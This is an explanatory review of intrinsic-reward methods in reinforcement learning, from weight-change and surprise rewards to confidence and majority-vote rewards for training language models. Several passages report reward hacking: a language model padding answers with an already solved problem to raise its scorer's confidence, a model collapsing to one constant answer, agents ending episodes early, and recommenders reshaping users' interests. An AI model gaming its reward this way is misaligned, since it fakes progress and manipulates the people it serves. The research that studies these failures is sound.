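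The jumping target shows the difference between rewarding weight change and rewarding variance. After a jump of 10, the updates that bring the estimate to the new value add up to about 10 and then stop until the next jump. The target jumps once every 200 steps on average, so it can supply about 0.05 of weight change per step, however often the agent looks. The variance of past predictions can stay high long after the estimate has caught up, so an agent rewarded for variance can keep earning reward from a target that is standing still.

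The result for Bayesian surprise is weak evidence about that reward in its proper form. Linke and colleagues attribute the failure to their assumption that every target follows a bell curve, and they note that the measure is meant for Bayesian learners. The errors in their formula can also make the reward negative when the variance shrinks slightly, although a KL divergence is never negative.

### When a better learner does not help

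Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should design better learners and pair them with simple rewards, ideally with no parameters to tune, instead of designing more complex rewards to prevent bad behaviour. The eight-target test supports this for weight change, but squared error, which is equally simple and also has no parameters, gave the worst result with Autostep.

The reason is that squared error does not include the step size, so slowing the updates cannot make the reward for watching the static fade. A better learner actually strengthens the robot's preference for the static:

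| Step size, static | Step size, gauge | Squared error, static | Squared error, gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

The static yields twice as much reward as the gauge when both use the same step size. It yields more than seven times as much with the better step sizes, mainly because the learner then follows the gauge so well. The conclusion therefore holds for rewards that depend on how far the learner moves, and simplicity alone is not enough.

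In the first test, three of the more complicated rewards led the agent to the drifting target even with fixed step sizes, so complex rewards do not always need a good learner. But these rewards depended on careful tuning, and their advantage did not carry over to the eight-target test. This is a serious objection to fragile rewards, though not to complexity as such, because an agent in a new environment cannot run thousands of configurations to find the right averaging window.

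### Whether ordinary optimisers are introspective

Linke and colleagues say that introspective learners are the most common kind in deep reinforcement learning, because optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp also adapt their updates. They report that RMSProp and AdaDelta gave results qualitatively similar to Autostep's.

For RMSProp, this is hard to reconcile with the algebra. The method divides a fixed rate η by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. For the one-weight learner, the step size is then η divided by the typical error, so

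weight change = η|δ| / √(average δ²)

This averages about 0.80η on both the static and the gauge. The division removes the static's advantage, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

The later paper *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) argues that step sizes must adapt separately for each feature if learners are to be introspective, and that Adam and RMSProp do not do this. It uses a variant of Autostep instead. In preliminary experiments, Adam was much less effective at tracking moving targets, even after tuning.

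Degris and colleagues compared ways of setting step sizes on a problem where the learner had to predict a number from 20 inputs. Fifteen of the inputs had no effect on the answer. The other five had weights of 1 or −1, and one of these weights changed sign every 20 steps. A good learner would use a step size near zero for the fifteen irrelevant inputs and a larger one for the other five. Adam and RMSProp ended up with the same step size for all 20, because the inputs had the same variance and shared the same prediction error. Both did slightly worse than plain gradient descent. IDBD found different step sizes and did as well as a learner that was given the best ones in advance.

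A second problem used a single drifting target with noise of variance 1, and the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 steps. Faster drift calls for a larger step size but also causes larger errors, so RMSProp reduced the step size when it should have increased it. IDBD kept the step size close to the best value throughout.

RMSProp happens to suit the robot's static and gauge because the static, which needs the smaller step size, also produces the larger errors. If the gauge drifted fast enough to produce larger errors than the static, RMSProp would instead give the gauge the smaller step size.

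### Filtering noise in the learner or in the reward

The alternative is to keep the learner unchanged and remove the noise from the reward. Hou and colleagues describe a family of methods that reward the agent only for reducible uncertainty, and their own reward for learning progress has the same aim.

Linke and colleagues object that such a reward compensates for poor learning. To lower the reward for noise, the system has to recognise that a learner is chasing it, and they argue that the learner could use the same information to stop. This argument applies well to Gradient-Momentum Coupling, whose momentum is much like Autostep's h. Both methods check whether a new gradient agrees with earlier ones, but Autostep uses the result to improve the learner, while Gradient-Momentum Coupling uses it only to calculate the reward.

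Filtering the reward also does not improve the predictions. With a fixed step size of 0.5, the estimate for the static is typically off by 0.58. A filtered reward might lead the robot to stop looking, but the estimate would then stay where the last frame left it. An introspective learner brings the estimate closer to zero while the reward fades.

Some filters also need a good learner. After filtering, Curiosity-Critic still gives noise about the same average reward as weight change does, so with a fixed step size of 0.5 the robot would still prefer the static to the gauge.

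The argument for fixing the learner is weaker when many predictions share the same weights. In Linke and colleagues' tests, every target has its own weight and step size, so slowing learning about the static doesn't affect learning about the gauge. In a neural network, one weight may help predict both a noisy screen and a learnable one. A small step size for that weight would protect it from the noise but also slow the useful learning, and a large one would do the opposite. Even if the system knew exactly which observations were noisy, it could not encode that knowledge in a step size for each weight, but it could encode it in a reward for each observation.

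The learner could instead scale its updates separately for each observation, but Autostep does not do this. Degris and colleagues describe how to optimise step sizes in deep networks in practice as an open research question, and they suggest combining Adam's normalisation with IDBD's direct optimisation. Until such a method works reliably, a designer with a large network may have to filter the reward even if fixing the learner would be better in principle.

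## Rewarding accurate or confident predictions

The rewards so far send the agent to places where its predictions are wrong, improving or changing. A designer who wants accurate predictions could instead reward accuracy directly, for example by setting R = −|δ|. This removes the noisy TV problem, because with α = 0.5 the robot receives a reward of −0.92 per look at the static. The reward is −0.29 for the gauge and eventually 0 for the wall, so in the long run the robot does best by facing the wall.

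Learning to predict the wall lowers the robot's reward at first. If the estimate starts 40 away from the correct value, the looks reduce the reward by 80 in total, so the wall becomes a better choice than the gauge only after about 275 looks. An agent that gives little weight to future reward may therefore avoid the wall and leave that prediction badly wrong. An agent that settles on the wall receives the maximum reward of zero, but the gauge's needle keeps drifting, and after 1,000 steps the typical error for the gauge is 10. The reward depends only on the prediction the robot is testing, so the robot can raise it by choosing easy tests.

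### The dark room objection

Critics have raised the same problem for predictive processing, a family of theories which hold that the brain's main aim is to minimise errors in predicting its sensory input. The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this to action by proposing that living things act to keep surprise low, where the surprise of an observation s is −log p(s). If so, an animal should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

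Hunger would not obviously drive an agent rewarded for accurate predictions out of a dark room. Sun and Firestone explain in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger there is highly predictable, because it grows steadily until the animal dies. Exploring could reduce prediction error in the long run, but that would not explain why people also seek surprise for its own sake, as when they ride rollercoasters.

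The standard reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark distinguish the entropy of the sensory input, H(s), from average surprise under the agent's model m, written H(s | m). Sensory entropy is low in a dark room, but an animal that evolved to expect light, food and movement will find the room very surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves presumably have models that fit those conditions.

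Suppose the robot always expects readings to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The static matches this expectation and has an average surprise of 1.42. A wall with a value of 40 has a surprise of about 801 every time the robot looks at it, even though its reading never changes. The robot will therefore prefer the static, even though the static has higher entropy.

However, the expectation now largely determines the behaviour. For almost any reward function r(s), a designer can choose a fixed model with p(s) proportional to e^r(s), and minimising surprise then has the same effect as maximising r. Such a reward is no longer intrinsic in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense, because it depends on what the readings mean. Sun and Firestone make a related objection to the theory of the brain, arguing that if people leave dark rooms because they predict they will, the same kind of answer could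 explain any behaviour. In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton had already argued that the principle becomes true by definition if it allows any expectations at all. Friston accepted the tautology and compared it to the one in natural selection.

Fixed expectations also have to persist despite contrary evidence. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by finding water or by revising the prediction, and people who fast seem to do the latter. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that goals are predictions with high precision, meaning they are weighted heavily against the evidence. Some are innate, and people acquire others through habit or from parents and peers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue instead that minimising expected error over the long term leads an agent to act curiously and leave the room. That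 reply brings back a reward for learning, along with the difficulties of measuring learning.

### Low surprise in unstable surroundings

An artificial agent that builds its model only from its own experience has no evolved expectations to keep it out of dark rooms. It can still learn useful behaviour if its surroundings never stay quiet by themselves. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this with the reward

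R = log p(s)

where p is a simple probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The agent also receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn how its actions affect which states will be familiar later.

In *Tetris*, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, leaving it empty contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward, and filling it contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30. New blocks keep arriving, so the agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or Random Network Distillation created more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and their scores fell.

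Other tests gave similar results. In *Doom*, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimise surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while the novelty-seeking methods made it jump off.

Berseth and colleagues note that in a calm environment the agent may find a trivial way to keep surprise low. They therefore compared the entropy of the states reached by an agent that minimises surprise, one that acts randomly and one trained with Random Network Distillation. Some of the entropies are negative, which is possible for continuous quantities.

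| Game | Random Network Distillation | Random actions | Surprise minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| *Doom* (DefendTheLine) | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| *Assault* | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| *Berzerk* | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| *River Raid* | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

In *Tetris* and *Doom*, random play produces about as much disorder as seeking novelty, and surprise minimisation removes much of it. *Berzerk* has little disorder for the agent to remove, and Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for the same reason. In *River Raid*, the trained agent reached more varied states than random play, so training failed even to minimise surprise.

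The good results also depended on changes to the games' rules. In *Doom*, the agent learned to end episodes as soon as possible, because each restart returned it to a familiar state. In *Tetris*, it could quickly stack pieces in one tower and lose. The *Tetris* reward is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it can never be positive, and a shorter episode gives the agent fewer steps on which to lose reward. Berseth and colleagues made the *Doom* player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, they cleared the board after a loss but continued the episode, so losing no longer stopped the negative rewards.

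Finding a quiet place can also require exploration. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only by searching for doors whose positions changed between episodes. It explored too little to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited locations. It then experienced more surprise early in each episode but much less later, just as the robot must make large errors before it can predict the wall.

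### Changing the data to make them predictable

The *Tetris* agent keeps surprise low by acting on the board. An agent that could feed itself a constant signal, an arrangement known as a delusion box, could keep surprise low without finding a predictable part of its environment. A prediction learner can also make its data easier to predict without a separate behaviour agent, if its predictions influence what happens next.

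In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a system that recommends articles and is judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by learning about its users or by changing which users it has and what they like. The second method is an example of what the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted collision, but it is a problem when the designer wanted better predictions about the system's existing users.

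Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause a shift "hidden" if the learning algorithm does not respond to it and "revealed" if it does. Their first test has two random targets, both with a mean of zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no variance on the next step. Raising the prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other target's variance from the next error. Ordinary gradient descent does not learn to do this because it follows only the gradient of the current loss.

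The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current round and defect.

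Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the step size. With large populations, learners often sacrificed current performance to make later data or rewards better, even though the loss and the reward had not changed.

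Selection had this effect even when it happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher and selection favours it. Even without a population, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs. Its policy usually repeated the previous action, so its estimate for defecting came disproportionately from rounds that followed a defection, when rewards were lower. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore did not guarantee a short-sighted agent.

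The third experiment simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on whether the top article interested them. In 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the user base faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained. These recommenders had caused more change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The simulation was built to allow such shifts, so it is evidence of how the training method affects them, not of how often real services cause them.

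To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefited from each sacrifice. This largely worked in the first two tests but not in the news simulation.

### Language models rewarded for confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the same network makes the predictions and produces the text they are about. It can become more confident by reasoning better, or by putting more probability on whatever it already tends to write.

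Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Several methods keep the algorithm but replace the correct answers with a reward computed from the model's own output:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p) |
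| Token-level entropy | −(average over tokens of H(p)) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) log π(y \| x) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and H is entropy. π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole response y to question x, and n is the length of y in tokens. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) instead proposes a reward based on the gradient norm.

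None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so greater confidence in a token changes the reward by the same amount whether that token is right or wrong. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, moving from probabilities of 90% and 10% to 99% and 1% raises self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61 and the token-level entropy reward from −0.33 to −0.06.

The early results were nevertheless good. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500, and two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

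| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty led to slightly lower scores in mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but higher scores in programming, which was not part of the training. A model half the size rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It started so low because it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain must have come from learning to give usable responses.

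Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated the two kinds of gain. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the three confidence rewards in the table all reduce the entropy of the model's output. They then trained Qwen models with each reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Their analysis of one 3-billion-parameter model on MATH500 gives these counts:

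| Training steps | Right answer in the right format | Right answer in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The paper's text reports that right answers fell to 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. The decline is therefore smaller than stated, though still clear. In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present answers it could already find. By step 40, its correctness had fallen by as much as its formatting had improved.

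Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became less frequent during training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. This drop is consistent with overconfidence but does not prove that losing these words caused the errors.

The gains also depended on the starting model. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. Zhang and colleagues made a series of intermediate models by averaging the weights of one such model with those of its base version. Those with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved significantly, while those at 0.436 or less barely improved. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving throughout.

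Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with self-certainty. Their result is hard to reconcile with the later decline, because they used the same problems, the same number of problems per update and one of the same models. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether maximising average self-certainty can sustain improvement, and instead rewards comparisons between responses and between levels of certainty.

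Zhao and colleagues found that the model being trained exploited its reward when a frozen copy of the original model calculated it. Around step 100, the model began to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the copy's confidence score, but the responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the current model calculated its own score.

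### Agreement among a model's own answers

Majority voting rewards agreement between answers instead of confidence in each token. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. In a large sample, the wrong answer wins the vote, so training makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If the correct answer starts at 60%, training raises accuracy towards 100%. Training on the majority vote can help greatly at first because a model's most common answer is more often right than a single sample.

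Encouraging varied answers does not correct a wrong majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Such exploration can keep the correct answer at, say, 10%, but cannot make it more probable than the wrong one.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At its best, training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. The peak matched the results of training on correct answers with two of the three training sets, and reached 75% of that level with the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems.

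On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This maximises the reward, because identical answers always agree. The constant answer is as predictable as the wall, and the model can produce it without solving anything. The collapse also suggests that specialised knowledge of mathematics does not protect a model indefinitely, although Zhang and colleagues used different rewards when they saw a Qwen2.5-Math model keep improving.

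Training on only 30 test questions did not have this effect. The model soon settled on one answer to each question, but the answers differed between questions and accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a question agree, their rewards all equal the group average, so training has nothing left to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can still increase agreement, which pushes it towards giving the same answer to every question.

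They tested three remedies:

- Stopping early worked with a validation set of only 1% of the DAPO problems, but it needs correct answers for those problems.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse. Choosing them by the size of the majority worked without correct answers.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed made training stable, with performance comparable to that of updated votes.

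The model has less influence over a reward based on stored answers than over one from a frozen scorer, which was the unstable choice in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A stored answer rewards only responses that match it, so the model gains nothing by adding an easy problem. A frozen scorer evaluates everything the model writes, including padding unrelated to the question. Freezing the source of a reward is therefore not enough to keep training stable if the model can still choose what that source evaluates. A stored answer can still be wrong, and training will then reinforce the error.

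The reward also affects how much damage a collapse does. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), rewards for certainty or low entropy concentrate probability on very few tokens, which affects performance on other tasks. After a collapse under majority voting, performance on programming and general knowledge stayed about the same, perhaps because the exploit mainly affected the final answer. The reasoning before the answer largely kept its structure, whereas Shafayat and colleagues observed random text.

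Later methods try to intervene before a wrong majority takes over. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, TTRL-Guard, that looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the votes. Another method, Co-rewarding, compares answers to differently worded versions of a question and uses a slowly updated teacher model. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers. If the model makes the same mistake in every version of a question, comparing its answers will not expose the mistake.

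## Weight-change rewards when actions have lasting effects

In the bandit tests, the robot could turn from the wall to the gauge in a single step, and where it looked never limited where it could look next. Suppose instead that the robot has wheels and the gauge hangs at the end of a long corridor. The robot then has to take many steps that teach it little before it reaches the gauge and can learn from its readings. The behaviour agent must therefore value each step for where it leads. The prediction learners can predict the outcome of a whole route as well as the next reading.

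### Many predictions from one stream of experience

A general value function is a prediction of how much of some signal an agent would collect if it followed a given policy from its current state. Its three components are the policy π, the signal, called the cumulant, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later amounts count for less. The discount can vary from step to step. The learner predicts the average, under π, of the discounted sum

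Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Gₜ₊₁

For example, suppose π drives the robot straight to the gauge. The cumulant is the needle's reading on arrival and zero before that, and γ is 0.9 until arrival, when it becomes 0. If the needle reads 2.0, the correct prediction is 2.0 when the gauge is one step away and 0.70 when it is eleven steps away.

The robot can follow only one policy at a time, but it can learn about many. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, each learner computes the error

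δ = c + γ Σ π(a′|s′)Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here c is the learner's own cumulant, and Q(s, a) is its prediction for taking action a and then following π. The sum covers every possible next action a′, weighted by the probability that π would choose it. Learning is off-policy: the update doesn't depend on the robot's actual next action, so a single step can update every learner, including those whose policies would choose a different one.

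The behaviour agent still has to supply suitable data. McLeod's 2021 thesis, *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, gives the example of a policy that always moves forward along a hallway. A robot that starts in the middle and follows this policy learns nothing about the part behind it. Maximising the cumulant can also fail to produce suitable data. If the cumulant is 1 whenever the robot touches a wall, the robot will stay at the wall and never learn how long it takes to get there.

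### Rewarding the sum of all weight changes

In the paper of the same name, McLeod, Lo and colleagues use weight change to decide where the agent goes. Their system runs the same loop as the bandit tests, except that every prediction learner updates on every step, using its own cumulant and discount. The intrinsic reward is the sum of the absolute changes in all the learners' weights. The behaviour agent learns from this reward and from the state it has reached.

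The agent therefore gets a larger reward for a step when several learners learn from it than when only one does. In the maze experiments, the system also subtracts 0.01 from the reward on every step. A constant like this had no lasting effect on the gradient bandit, but here it adds up over long, uninformative routes and encourages the agent to try others.

McLeod and colleagues chose weight change because of Linke and colleagues' bandit results and did not compare it with other intrinsic rewards. Their experiments therefore test how to make such a system work, rather than which reward is best.

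### Two moving targets

As with the wall in the bandit tests, the reward for visiting a constant signal fades as the learner predicting it improves. If the signal is at the end of a corridor, the agent's estimate of the corridor's value can stay high for a while after the reward has faded. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in value estimates, and that learning from changing rewards takes more data.

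One response is to give the agent the information that determines the reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) does this for rewards based on visit counts and similar statistics. With the counts as part of its input, the agent can treat a new room and a familiar room as different situations, each with its own fixed reward. This improved exploration in several hard tasks. But for weight change, the agent would need at least the learners' weights and step sizes, which is far more information than a set of counts.

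The best weights for the prediction learners also depend on the agent's behaviour, because it determines which states they see. Suppose one weight has to serve two places whose correct values are 0 and 10. If the agent spends 90% of its time in the first place, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 1. If it spends 90% of its time in the second, the best estimate is 9. A change in behaviour therefore moves the weight even when the world stays the same, and the agent is rewarded for that movement as if it were learning. If each place had its own weight, the best estimates would stay at 0 and 10 however the agent divided its time between them.

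The system could reweight its updates to match the states each learner's own policy would visit, but the correction factors are often close to zero, which almost stops learning. McLeod and colleagues instead specified, for each learner, the states in which its prediction matters. They tested this in an open square with a goal in each corner, where each learner needed accurate predictions only in its own quarter. Concentrating the updates there reduced the error and sped up learning. The smaller updates elsewhere also reduced the intrinsic reward in those states, so the agent had less reason to visit them.

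### Separating the route from the reading

The main remedy in the paper is to learn the stable and changing parts of a prediction separately. Suppose that a list of features x(s, a) describes each step, and that the expected cumulant is a weighted sum of those features, x · w. The successor features ψ are the discounted sum of the features that the agent would encounter under π:

ψ(s, a) = average of [x(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′)]

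Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The gauge needs only one feature, which equals 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere. Eleven steps away, ψ is 0.35, and w is the needle's reading. If the needle moves from 2.0 to 3.0, the learner only has to change w, and the prediction at that point rises from 0.70 to 1.05. The same change updates the predictions elsewhere in the corridor, whereas a learner that stores a separate value for each place would have to correct them all.

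McLeod and colleagues prove that, if ψ is exact, the squared error in the predictions is at most 1/(1 − γ)² times the squared error in the estimated cumulants. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 100. Their bound on the prediction error falls roughly as (log T)/T with the number of samples T, while the corresponding bound for ordinary learning falls no faster than 1/√T. The result describes how quickly predictions recover when a signal changes, excluding the time needed to learn ψ.

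The behaviour agent can use the same separation. For each of the prediction learners' policies, it estimates how much intrinsic reward it would collect by taking each possible action and then following that policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This method is called generalised policy improvement, and it does at least as well as every one of those policies if the estimates are exact.

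### Which goals the agents visited

The first experiments used a T-shaped maze with four goals. Each goal had its own learner, which predicted a signal that was zero everywhere except at that goal. Two goals gave constant values between −10 and 10, one gave noisy values with a mean of 1 and a variance of 25, and one gave a value that drifted with a variance of 0.01 per step. A good agent would visit all four goals at first and then mostly the drifting one.

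The noise makes this difficult. Suppose the agent visits a goal every ten steps and its learner uses a step size of 0.5. The formulas for the one-weight learner then give an average weight change of 2.3 per visit for the noisy goal and 0.15 for the drifting goal. The drifting goal becomes more rewarding only once the noisy goal's step size falls below about 0.036.

McLeod and colleagues began with a fixed behaviour that visited all the goals equally often and averaged the results over 30 runs. Learners with successor features had lower error than Tree Backup, an ordinary off-policy method, mainly because they tracked the drifting signal better. Least-squares learning, which weights old and recent readings equally, did worst.

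They then let the agent choose its own route, using either successor features or Tree Backup to learn its predictions. With successor features, the agent soon ignored the noisy goal and settled on the drifting one. The paper reports that with Tree Backup the agent wrongly concentrated on the noisy goal. The thesis gives a milder account, in which the Tree Backup agents also moved towards the drifting goal, but more slowly and less consistently.

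McLeod concludes from this behaviour that learners with successor features are more introspective. This is probably because the weight for each goal's signal works like the one-weight learner from the bandit tests. The weight is trained directly on the signal, so the step-size method can distinguish drift from noise. A Tree Backup learner also has to adjust its values along the route, where the targets depend on other changing estimates.

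The method for choosing routes mattered less in this maze. When the prediction learners used successor features, generalised policy improvement and Expected Sarsa, a standard method that learns the value of each action, gave similar errors. In a continuous version of the maze, where nearby positions shared weights, generalised policy improvement did clearly better. Its agent kept returning to the drifting goal, which the Sarsa agent struggled to do.

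The success depended on hand-made features. When McLeod and colleagues gave generalised policy improvement a general-purpose set with about three times as many features, it failed to learn an effective policy. Small errors can also accumulate along a route. If the features wrongly imply a cumulant of 0.1 on every step, the prediction for a long route is too high by about 1 when γ = 0.9. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) calls finding useful signals for successor features a central challenge.

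### Step sizes, replay and a car in a valley

All the Tree Backup and successor-feature agents in these maze experiments used Auto, a variant of Autostep. The Tree Backup agents were slow to leave the noisy goal even though Auto could adapt their step sizes. McLeod and colleagues did not run the same system with and without step-size adaptation, so the experiments do not measure how much adaptation contributed.

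The nearest comparison comes from a test of experience replay, in which learners train again on stored experience. The thesis compares replay using the Adam optimiser with learning from each step once using Auto, so both the optimiser and the use of replay changed. Replay made Tree Backup worse, probably because old readings of the drifting signal pulled its predictions towards outdated values. Successor-feature learners replayed only the stable part, ψ, and learned faster early on, but this advantage was gone by the end.

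In the last experiment, the learners used fixed step sizes. Each agent drove a car in a valley and learned one prediction about reaching the left wall and another about reaching the top of the right-hand hill. The car's engine is too weak to take it straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build momentum. Over 250,000 steps, both ways of learning behaviour gave lower prediction errors than random actions. Both learning agents often reached the left wall, but only the one with generalised policy improvement learned to reach the hilltop effectively.

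Neither signal was noisy, so the experiment does not show that weight change works without adaptive step sizes when there is noise. The experiment also favoured generalised policy improvement, which chose actions by evaluating policies that McLeod and colleagues had already trained for reaching each side, for 500,000 steps each. The Sarsa agent had to discover the rocking motion for itself.

### A comparison with variance

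Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, tested their method, GVFExplorer, against McLeod and colleagues' reward. GVFExplorer estimates how much the discounted sums vary after each action and takes the more variable actions more often, without rewarding learning. If the learners' policies are equally likely to choose two actions, and one has 25 times the variance of the other, the agent takes the more variable action five times as often.

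This method sends the agent to noisy signals by design. When data are limited and the aim is to estimate a mean, a noisy signal does need more samples than a constant one. But like a reward for prediction error, the method alone gives the agent no reason to leave once the learner has found the mean.

In simulated grids of 20 by 20 cells, GVFExplorer had lower errors than the weight-change agent, including in a test with one noisy and one drifting signal. The weight-change agent had particular trouble with 40 predictions, made by combining four policies with ten constant signals between 50 and 100. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the signals' different sizes, since larger values produce larger weight changes. These values differed by at most a factor of two, but predictions in a real robot could differ far more. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the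 weight change by 100. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may also need a correction for large differences in scale.

### When a learned place becomes new again

So far, the reward at a place with a fixed signal has fallen as the learner has improved. But a neural network uses the same weights for many places, so training on new ones can overwrite what it learned about old ones (catastrophic forgetting). When the agent returns to a place the network has forgotten, its predictions are wrong again, and a reward for prediction error or weight change rises.

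Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found this with Random Network Distillation in the Atari game *Jamesbond*. Every episode starts with the same image, but the intrinsic reward for that image kept rising during training. As the agent improved, it survived longer and spent more time in later scenes, so the network trained on many other images before seeing the first one again.

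They reproduced the effect in a grid of 100 cells, each with its own fixed pattern of random numbers. The agent moved at random and could not return to its starting cell within an episode. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the error for the starting cell kept falling. The error rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the one before, and also when the agent never went back to the starting cell.

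Hwang and colleagues tested whether forgetting harms exploration by rewarding an agent for rarely seen observations in the six-room MiniGrid maze and making the stored observation counts decay. Without decay, the agent reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when the counts lost 0.05% at every iteration, and its task reward was almost zero when they lost 0.1%. At that rate, a count halves after about 690 iterations without a visit. The experiment controls the amount of forgetting precisely, but it applies the same decay rate to every count, whereas a neural network forgets some places much faster than others.

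To prevent forgetting, FARCuriosity divides the environment among several curiosity networks. If the prediction error rises above ten times its recent average, the system stores the current network and starts a new one. It brings a stored network back when the agent sees an observation very similar to the one at which it stored that network. Stored networks do not train on other places, so they cannot forget. The table shows average scores in six of the 16 Atari games tested, with three runs per game.

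| Game | No intrinsic reward | Random Network Distillation | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jamesbond* | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
| *River Raid* | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 1,353 | 2,348 |
| *Wizard of Wor* | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 210 | 0 |

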